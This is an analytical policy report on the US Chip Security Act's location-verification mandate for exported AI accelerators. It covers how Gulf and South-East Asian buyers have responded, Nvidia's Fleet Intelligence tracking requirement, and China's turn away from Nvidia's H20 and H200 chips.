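Supporters say that tracking would put very little burden on an honest buyer, even without easier licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the median accuracy of electronic checks at about 60 miles (97 km), and *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). The Action Fund adds that the software could not detect what a chip is computing, slow it down or switch it off. Data-centre operators already record the power use and temperature of each GPU, using monitoring tools that Nvidia promotes. These records are more sensitive than a rough location because power use can reveal when a company is training a model.

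These claims accurately describe the signal itself. A signed random number and a travel time contain no information about a bank's customers or a ministry's model. But the accuracy of the location estimate depends on how many servers take part. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that each server's measurement places the chip somewhere inside a circle, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. More well-placed servers make the overlap smaller. GeoComply, which sells location technology, regards the extra precision as an advantage, but a buyer might not.

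The legal guarantees are weaker than the technical ones:

| Supporters' assurance | What the June 2026 text guarantees | What depends on Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate location only | No limit on precision | Which method to use, and whether to keep a record of each chip's location and user |
| No view of data or workloads | No duty to report workloads, but no ban on requiring it | Stronger mechanisms later, with priority for reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks |
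| No power to disable chips | The section does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofence | Any use of its other legal powers |
| No new hardware | The section does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks | Whether sellers may choose hardware methods themselves |
| Less data than vendors collect | No limit on the total | What sellers and operators must hand over for the record |

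The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause it quotes does not ban any of them.

The Action Fund also says that companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text would let Commerce verify a chip's owner and location itself, and require anyone involved in selling, distributing or guarding the chip to supply information for its records. Commerce could also require a report if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is outside forbidden places. An honest operator with a long network fault might then have to explain itself to BIS. Commerce could write a narrower rule, but buyers will not know until it does.

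Supporters have a better answer to the comparison with the Clipper chip. Clipper needed special hardware, but electronic location checks can run on existing chips after a software update, and they don't let officials read anyone's messages. The Action Fund adds that companies would run the process openly, whereas Clipper was a classified programme. This last difference depends on how Commerce sets up the system, but the first two alone make Clipper a poor guide to how buyers would react to a well-explained location check.

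Electronic checks intrude least on a buyer's premises and may also be good value for the government. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than electronic checks. Commerce would therefore have a financial reason to avoid sending inspectors everywhere. CSET is less enthusiastic than advocates such as the Foundation for American Innovation, which calls the technology low-cost. CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

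### What an honest buyer could gain

Legitimate buyers might want tracking because it could protect them from suspicion. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, notes in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS cannot reliably trace chips after export. Officials may therefore judge a company partly by its country. Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore all appear in the smuggling cases that Cotton and Huizenga listed for Lutnick, so honest data centre operators there have a reputational problem they did not cause.

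If Washington paused licences for Malaysia after one such case, a neocloud in Johor with two years of signed replies could show that its 5,000 GPUs had stayed there. A competitor with only invoices and photographs would struggle to prove the same, especially after the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and its records feed into BIS audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

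But the June text does not entitle a buyer with a clean record to anything, including protection from a sudden halt in supplies. Commerce is free to vary the checks, so it could apply lighter ones to a company with a good record, or stricter ones to the neocloud in Johor because of its neighbours.

A location record is also only a partial defence. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Buyers accused of renting computing power to the wrong customer would need customer records to clear themselves, and those are far more sensitive than a location.

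Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill in a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026. ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), which draws on an NBC News report, says they argued that the bill would close gaps in export controls and make American chip companies more competitive. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) also describes the signatories as technology-tracking firms. The letter shows that industry is not united against the mandate, but the signatories are not chipmakers. A legal duty to track chips would create demand for tracking services, and these firms would not lose the sale if a foreign customer chose Huawei.

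GeoComply is arguing for a policy that could bring it business. It published its February 2026 paper for the bill with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, and GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* invites compliance teams to book a demonstration. The company has relevant experience, since its technology runs on more than 200 million devices. It argues that US sanctions rules already push online financial services to check where their users are, so similar checks on chips would be nothing new. The comparison is reasonable evidence that location checks can become routine. It is weaker evidence that customers would stay, because a chip buyer with doubts about the US government might want a supplier outside US rules, and the typical bank customer has no such wish.

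### Where the supporters' case is weakest

Supporters mostly answer fears about tracking by explaining what the technology can and cannot do. That helps only if buyers believe it, and Flynn's DQIndia article was about the impression a mandate would create. Washington has already given buyers some grounds for suspicion. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. An open system with published rules would be better than hidden trackers, but a foreign ministry that has read about the hidden ones may doubt that the rules describe everything Washington does. Having an independent party run the servers, as CSET recommends, would probably reassure the ministry more than another statement from Nvidia.

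Any guarantee in the bill also lasts only until Congress changes it. At least one supporter, Representative Foster, already wants to go further, with a plan for operating licences. Under the June text, Commerce would review possible enhancements within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. If the bill becomes law this month, those reviews will run until late 2031. New requirements would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country, so chips already installed would be exempt unless their owner moved or sold them. This would protect buyers who keep their chips, though it might lower the resale value. But the Foundation for American Innovation welcomes the prospect that a firmware update could locate Nvidia chips that have already left the country. A cautious buyer could conclude that the terms may change after delivery.

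The Center for AI Safety Action Fund assumes that countries with access to American chips will choose them over "inferior Chinese alternatives". That is reasonable to expect of a company training a large model, but many buyers need less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that smaller models, which may not have been built with the most advanced chips, are gaining value as people adopt them for specific applications. A hospital network that wants a small model to summarise patient records cares about reliability, price and control of its data, and a slower chip may be fast enough. It could keep its Nvidia servers for demanding work and process the patient records on hardware that American law doesn't require anyone to track.

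## What buyers outside China have said and what conditions they have accepted

Foreign buyers have hardly mentioned tracking, though both sides of the debate predict how they will feel about it. Governments and data-centre companies in the Gulf and South-East Asia have commented on American chip policy many times since late 2025, mostly about licences, delays and the loss of Chinese customers. The conditions they have agreed to are more informative. Companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have taken on security and reporting duties to get American chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its tracking software.

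### What buyers complain about

A foreign buyer might dislike American chip policy for at least four reasons. The US government could learn where the chips are, find a way to switch them off, or delay the next licence. The buyer might also feel too dependent on one foreign country. Only a complaint about tracking bears directly on the Chip Security Act, though the fear of a remote shutdown is closely related.

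Malaysia is a good place to look for such complaints because it has a large data-centre industry and features in several smuggling cases. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Two days later Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysian data centres should comply. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), he thought the rule would give investors "clear direction", and he planned to ask Washington about licensing and about services to third parties. His only protest was that nobody should accuse tenants in Malaysia of re-exporting chips without first providing names and shipping documents.

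Tracking could supply some of that proof, and Malaysia may start collecting its own. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a possible law under which companies planning data centres would disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they bring in. A government considering such a law could hardly object in principle to someone else counting the chips, though it might prefer to keep the records in Malaysia.

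Singapore's response was also about access. In a joint statement quoted in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies". The home affairs ministry was more critical, saying that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's own smuggling investigations, despite repeated requests. Its complaint of too little American cooperation is almost the opposite of the fear that ITI describes.

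People in the industry have talked mainly about money. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes Samuel Tan, a property consultant, as saying that projects could struggle to get funding if they rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with US rules. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought that up to half of South-East Asia's contracted future capacity "may not happen". Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity, expecting Chinese clients to use half of it.

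A demand from Nvidia caused similar worries earlier in November. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, relays a Financial Times report that the company wanted its data-centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one reaction that "It will definitely hurt business." It probably will, but unlike a location check, a cap on Chinese revenue makes a neocloud lose customers.

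Officials and executives in the Gulf have mostly expressed satisfaction. When Washington approved chip sales to the UAE in November 2025, the Emirati ambassador welcomed the decision as "another milestone" in relations (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). After Washington relaxed its export controls further in July 2026, Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of the Emirati cloud company Core42, said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Both men spoke just after their side had got something it wanted, so their statements are weak evidence of how they view the conditions attached.

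Only two comments from sellers or buyers mention tracking by name, and both became public through American companies. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, while a sales executive in Illinois is willing to use it. Fear of a remote shutdown and unease about dependence on the United States also appear mainly in American accounts, such as Flynn's testimony about European cloud policy and CSIS's discussion of the F-35, neither of which quotes anyone who was choosing an accelerator.

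Foreign officials have good reasons to keep quiet, however. Garekar reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could impose broader trade restrictions on them. Mustaffa reports that the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, and that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of approved investment. A trade minister in that position would be unwise to attack an American anti-smuggling measure publicly. A neocloud has even less reason to complain in public, because Nvidia decides how many chips it gets.

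The Gulf and South-East Asia may also be poor guides to the rest of the world, so the lack of complaints there doesn't show that buyers in Japan, South Korea, India or Europe would consent. BIS explains in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that it has enforced its worldwide licence requirement for the strongest chips only in certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parents in places such as China. A buyer in Tokyo or Munich has therefore usually needed no licence, and tracking might be the first American control it notices, whereas a neocloud in Johor already faces many.

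### The conditions on chips for G42 and Humain

The clearest cases of foreign buyers accepting American conditions are G42, a technology company linked to the Emirati state, and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. In its November 2025 *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Department of Commerce approved purchases by each company equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Business Recorder reports that 35,000 of these chips are worth an estimated $1 billion, or a little under $29,000 each. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered less than 6 per cent of what it wanted.

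Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would discuss with the companies and then monitor. The department did not say what the requirements were. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising them as part of a clearer plan for exports to the Gulf, which suggests they were still not public. The best available outline is in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. It says that some unnamed UAE companies have built systems for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion to satisfy earlier US approvals. The firm expects Washington to want similar systems from other companies in the region.

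On 10 July 2026, BIS let the UAE government and two Emirati AI companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* names the companies as G42 and Core42. The companies keep this status automatically only until 6 April 2027. BIS wants them to "become U.S. companies" by then, and they must apply for a new approval if they don't. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define that phrase.

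Any comparison with location verification has to leave some gaps:

| Condition | What is public | Compared with a location check |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Some UAE companies have systems for physical security and cybersecurity | Much heavier, since it affects buildings, staff and networks |
| Reporting | BIS monitors compliance continuously, but the content of the reports is secret | May be lighter or heavier, and may already include locations |
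| Preventing diversion | Some UAE companies have dedicated systems | Has the same purpose, perhaps with different methods |
| End users | For licence-free supply, BIS must have approved the recipient and every end user | Restricts who may use the hardware, which a location check cannot show |
| Nationality | G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 2027 or reapply | No equivalent; could change who owns or runs the company |

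A company that has rebuilt its security systems to American specifications is unlikely to reject chips because they must send signed replies to a server. G42's chips may already do this, since nobody outside the arrangement knows what the reports contain. The Gulf cases are therefore good evidence that large state-backed buyers will accept intrusive oversight when they can't get the chips without it, but they don't show how those buyers feel about location checks in particular.

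The UAE also seems to be an example of the bargain that supporters of the Chip Security Act describe, in which a buyer accepts monitoring in return for easier access. G42 went from a capped purchase under conditions to licence-free supply in about eight months. BIS wrote in the July rule that it would judge other commercial applicants partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record".

But the rule gives many other reasons for favouring the UAE, including the country's help in a military operation, its status as a Major Defense Partner and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. A neocloud in Johor could comply perfectly and have none of these to offer. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for easing the controls. If they are right,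 compliance may have had little to do with the decision. The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain gained nothing from it, although Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become a template for other partners.

The deadline for becoming US companies could also affect how the Chip Security Act would treat G42. Under the June 2026 text, companies headquartered in the United States could meet the requirement with an attestation, the least burdensome form of tracking. If G42 moved its headquarters to satisfy BIS, it might face lighter tracking than a competitor headquartered in the UAE. BIS would decide whether the move made G42 a US company.

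### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free, optional tool. In a May blog post described by Martin, the company promoted it as a way to see all of a customer's GPUs around the world, monitor the health of their systems and confirm cryptographically that the GPUs are intact. Nvidia offers it as a managed service and as an open-source project. Customers can inspect the published code, which ought to ease some fears about hidden functions.

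The tool also checks whether chips are where they should be, using telemetry (readings that servers send automatically) and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers who install it therefore get a useful maintenance service along with the location check. However, the maintenance data may be more sensitive than the location. A cautious operator would want to know which readings leave the building, how long Nvidia keeps them and whether BIS could ask for them.

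By the end of November 2026, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than three times the number of chips in G42's first approval, and a sixth of what Humain said it wanted to buy. Nvidia has not said how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States or how many belong to customers who were free not to join. Some foreign customers already had a strong reason to join. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners.

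On 30 November, the day before three days of congressional hearings were due to begin, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all non-US neoclouds. It will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that shipped products are still there. Stanciuc notes that Bloomberg's reporters described the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The company gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

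Within two years, Fleet Intelligence went from an optional tool to a condition of partner status, and then to a general requirement for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia may have had little choice in the last step. Still, foreign customers who worry that today's modest rule will grow can cite this as a recent case where a requirement expanded even though the seller had a commercial reason to avoid losing customers.

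The most detailed reaction comes from Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has an Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the government's new licensing rules were "another hurdle" that could slow sales to honest customers, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". He was much warmer about Fleet Intelligence. He said that if promising to install it would help his customers get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

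Rudometkin's view fits the supporters' argument well, because he objected to delay and suspicion and saw tracking as a possible way to reduce both. But he runs sales for an American company, so he has no reason to fear the US government the way a foreign ministry might. He also made faster approval for customers who install the tool a condition, and nobody, including Nvidia and Congress, has promised that.

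No neocloud is known to have cancelled an order or switched supplier over the requirement. But only five days have passed, and a company that wanted to switch would first have to find other chips. Neoclouds' next purchase negotiations will be better evidence, particularly if any of them ask for limits on what Nvidia may pass to BIS.

The requirement also doesn't cover some of the buyers who matter most to the industry's argument. It applies to neoclouds, which rent out computing power, but not to a foreign ministry, bank or university that runs its own servers. Such buyers are more likely to have secrets to protect, so a defence ministry might refuse the software even if every neocloud installed it without complaint.

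### The rule on remote access

The effect of Fleet Intelligence is hard to separate from that of the Commerce Department rule announced two weeks earlier. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, firms such as Megaspeed International had built a business on such rentals. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is under investigation there and in the United States over alleged diversion of chips, which it denies. The United States put it and six related companies on a trade blacklist on 24 November.

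The rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Faisal reports that a data centre anywhere abroad also needs a licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China. If these are the points that BIS normally uses to rate chips, the limit equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. A large Chinese developer could easily exceed that.

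TechSpot reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Garekar reports a delay of 90 days after publication. According to Faisal, the rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days later, to comply. This probably explains why the two reports differ.

For many South-East Asian operators, this rule is a much bigger problem than Fleet Intelligence. It can take away some of their customers, and it requires operators to find out who ultimately owns each remaining customer. It also puts them at a disadvantage to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which get exemptions. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and lighter treatment for the American clouds.

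A fall in orders from Malaysian neoclouds would be weak evidence that buyers were leaving American technology. Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur gives up waiting for a local neocloud to get its licence and rents from Microsoft instead. The neocloud may then order fewer Nvidia chips, but if Microsoft serves the bank with American accelerators, no business has gone to Huawei.

Investors reacted to the remote-access rule before Nvidia announced the wider Fleet Intelligence requirement. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data-centre business, fell by as much as 19.35 per cent during the day (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026). Nvidia's announcement came 13 days later, so it cannot have caused the fall. From now on, dates will be less helpful for separating the effects of the two measures, because both could affect any purchase.

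A better comparison would use buyers who face tracking but are largely unaffected by the remote-access rule. A Norwegian neocloud with no Chinese customers must install Fleet Intelligence, but the remote-access rule should hardly affect it. If such companies began adding non-US accelerators, tracking would be a plausible cause, though not the only one. Nvidia also reportedly wants neoclouds' customer lists, and many Europeans have broader worries about relying on the United States. A Malaysian neocloud that rents half its servers to Chinese firms would provide very little evidence, because it would have strong reasons to look for other chips even without tracking.

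The way Washington made the rule may also affect how buyers see tracking. BIS normally drafts such rules and asks other departments for comments. This time, according to the official release quoted by TechSpot, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule or directed its writing. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called that unprecedented and concluded that the White House had forced a reluctant Commerce Department to publish it. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that another rule might come just as suddenly. The Chip Security Act's promises about what BIS may ask for would then reassure buyers less, because BIS does not always make the decision.

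### How far a vendor's requirement tests a government mandate

ITI distinguishes between a company that checks its own products and a government that orders it to, and Fleet Intelligence falls between the two. Nvidia owns the software and requires customers by contract to use it, but the announcement describes it as a way for customers to verify their chips "for BIS audits", and Huang has promised to share information with the government. Customers who don't want the US government to know where their chips are have much the same reason to reject Fleet Intelligence as to reject the Act.

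If many neoclouds refused Nvidia's free tool and gave tracking as the reason, the industry's case would be much stronger. A US mandate would probably bother those companies at least as much, since it would add legal penalties and leave Nvidia less room to make exceptions.

Widespread acceptance of the neocloud requirement would help supporters less, because it wouldn't test the political part of the objection. Neocloud managers mostly have to satisfy lenders and customers. No minister has to justify the requirement to parliament, where a law passed in Washington would be harder to defend than a supplier's standard terms.

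Nvidia's requirement applies only to Nvidia's chips, so a neocloud that objects to it could buy from AMD, another American company. The Act would cover both companies' chips, leaving only non-US accelerators for buyers determined to avoid tracking. Nvidia's lost sales would therefore overstate the move to non-US suppliers if some of those sales went to AMD. Neoclouds that stay with Nvidia probably don't mind its software very much, unless AMD's chips are unsuitable or hard to get.

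A buyer might prefer the law in one respect, because its requirements would be more public than Nvidia's. Parliament and the press can read the Act, and Commerce would have to publish draft rules before imposing them, whereas Nvidia can change its contracts in private. Faisal notes that Nvidia has not published its reported demand for customer lists and declined to comment on it. A buyer who worries more about requirements expanding over time than about American law itself might welcome a statute with clear limits, if Congress wrote one.

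The Act may change little in practice for neoclouds already running Fleet Intelligence. The June text lets Commerce choose among electronic checks, audits and inventories. If Commerce decided that Nvidia's tool was good enough, these companies could comply with software they already had. The Act would then matter mainly to banks, ministries and universities that run their own servers, and to customers of other American chipmakers.

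### Buyers who cannot easily say no

Buyers have accepted these conditions while demand for Nvidia chips has exceeded supply. According to the report that Faisal summarises, Nvidia can take back chips if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. In July, Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* reported that the company had halved its list of Asian buyers and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. A neocloud that is still on the list after such a cut will probably install whatever software Nvidia asks for.

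Suppose a neocloud expects to make $20 million from its next batch of Nvidia servers and $5 million from the best alternative. It will accept any conditions that it thinks will cost it less than $15 million, including the trouble of explaining them to its own customers. Agreeing to tracking therefore shows only that the company expects it to cost less than that. If a rival's chips improve until the gap is $1 million, the same company might switch to them to avoid the same tracking software, even though its view of tracking hasn't changed.

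The evidence from 2026 is stronger against immediate switching than against later hedging, because a resentful buyer can sign Nvidia's terms today and spend the next two years quietly making its software run on other chips.

G42 and Core42 will soon be a more visible case. If they become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have accepted a far more intrusive condition than a location check. If they decline, BIS will have to decide whether their compliance record is good enough for them to keep receiving chips, and other Gulf buyers will see how much their own cooperation is likely to help them.

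## China's turn from Nvidia and the part tracking played in it

China is the clearest case of a government citing US tracking proposals while steering buyers away from American accelerators. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. The regulator mentioned American calls for tracking, and over the next few months Nvidia sold almost no H20s in China. But Beijing had been discouraging H20 purchases since 2024, before the Chip Security Act existed, and Washington had blocked the sales in April 2025. Tracking therefore gave Beijing another reason for a policy it was already pursuing.

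### Sales before the tracking bill

*China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips* (Li, Hawkins and Wu, September 2024) reported that regulators were encouraging companies to buy domestic AI chips instead of Nvidia's H20. The regulators wanted to support Chinese chipmakers and prepare technology companies for further US restrictions, though they would still tolerate some foreign purchases. TrendForce calls these instructions "window guidance", informal advice with no legal force, and says some companies disregarded it. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had reportedly ordered more than 200,000 H20s that year for over $2 billion. It may have had little choice, because Huawei was delivering its Ascend 910B too slowly for ByteDance's needs, according to a Reuters source cited in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024).

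Nvidia's Chinese business grew despite the guidance. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), and the quarterly figures come from its report for the three months to April 2026.

| Period | Revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| Year to 28 January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to 26 January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
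| Year to 25 January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $9.66 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | $4.55 billion | 6% |

These figures include gaming cards and networking equipment as well as accelerators. They are also based on where the customer is headquartered, so they can include chips that a Chinese company installed abroad. China's share of the total fell partly because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew fast. In the year to January 2026, the share halved, but revenue from Chinese customers fell by only about a fifth.

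Nearly all of the fall between the two quarters was in data-centre products from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H20. Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of these to China in the quarter to April 2025 and none in the same quarter a year later (Nvidia, 2026). Its other revenue from Chinese customers fell from about $5.1 billion to $4.55 billion, assuming that both figures count the same customers. Chinese companies were therefore still buying other Nvidia products.

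H20 sales to China first collapsed because the Trump administration blocked them in April 2025, a month before Representative Huizenga introduced the tracking bill. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended on 27 July, four days before the regulator's summons. Fear of tracking can't have caused this, because Chinese companies could not legally get the chips.

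### The summons of 31 July 2025

In mid-July the administration reversed the ban, and Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s. On 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips and devices might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips and operating systems. Two days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification.

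The regulator then summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Officials said in a statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features on exported advanced chips. They also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technologies were mature, and they told the company to explain the H20's backdoor risks and hand over supporting documents. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) says the remark about lawmakers appeared to refer to the Chip Security Act. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) made the connection openly the same day by describing Senator Cotton's version of the bill.

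The regulator did not name the experts. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator had also combined two capabilities that the bill treated separately. As introduced, the bill would have required location checks but only asked officials to study ways of changing how an illicitly acquired chip functions.

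A summons has little legal force. Chinese law does not normally treat one as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs, which expected any fine on Nvidia to be at most 500,000 yuan. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies grew wary of the firm. Beijing had therefore used security grounds against an American chipmaker two years before the tracking bill.

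Regulators also put private pressure on Nvidia's customers, though reports disagree about when it began. TipRanks, citing the Financial Times, says that about a week after Lutnick's remarks, which would be before the summons, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to pause H20 orders. GDN Online cites a mid-August report in The Information that said the instruction came within the previous two weeks. Both dates fall after the bill's introduction and Lutnick's remarks, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

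The industry ministry also asked companies why they needed H20s when they could buy domestic chips. China's main planning agency asked technology companies not to buy any Nvidia chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

The best evidence that tracking really worried Chinese officials is a Bloomberg article of 12 August, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Its reporters interviewed more than half a dozen people familiar with Beijing's policy discussions, who said officials were concerned both about location tracking and remote shutdown and with moving companies to Chinese chips. A regulator might invent a security worry for a public statement but would have less reason to do so in private. The guidance was also strictest for government and national security work, where a real backdoor would do the most harm.

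However, in some of the notices, officials asked companies whether they had found any security problems in Nvidia's hardware, which suggests that the officials were still looking for proof. They also asked why companies preferred the H20 to local alternatives, a question unrelated to tracking.

### From the H20 to the H200

By late August 2025, Washington had licensed some H20 sales on the unusual condition that Nvidia give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, noted that the government had not yet published a regulation for this arrangement (Fortune (2025)). On its November earnings call, Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter to October, roughly 1 per cent of what it had shipped to China in the last quarter before the ban.

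If fears of tracking cost Nvidia any sales, they probably did so in those three months, when Washington allowed the chip and Beijing was discouraging it. Those fears could have cost Nvidia at most the full shortfall of about $4.5 billion that quarter. They probably cost it far less, because industrial policy, Lutnick's remarks and Washington's unfinished terms were also holding back purchases.

In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The first licences came in February 2026 and covered small amounts. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection before shipment, which also made it subject to a 25 per cent import tariff. That route was unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who feared tampering. Nvidia had earned nothing from these licences when it filed its report for the quarter to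 April, and it did not know whether China would let the chips in.

Beijing then relaxed its restrictions a little. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article, cites a July report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the following months. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October.

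At the beginning of November, however, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Most of these chips can't be part of the $2.4 billion, because that would be only $4,000 per chip. It is unclear who owns them.

On 17 November, Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's choice to give up the sales rather than keep risking Washington's disapproval. Consistent with that account, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. But Beijing had already been refusing most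 deliveries, which also gave Nvidia a good reason to stop shipping.

*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. That alone is weak evidence, because Nvidia made the same assumption in August for data-centre computing products and then sold the $2.4 billion of Hopper products in the quarter the forecast covered. The halt in shipments is better evidence that sales will now stay close to zero.

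### Why Beijing discouraged the purchases

China's policy of replacing imports explains most of this sequence. It predates the tracking bill and fits what Beijing did in 2026, when officials allowed H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and reserved inference for domestic suppliers as far as they could. If officials had mainly feared that Washington could locate or disable Nvidia's chips, they would have had good reason to keep them out of the training of China's most valuable models. Security concerns could also explain the split, since a remote shutdown would do more immediate damage to a service with millions of users than to a training run, but protecting the domestic industry is the simpler explanation.

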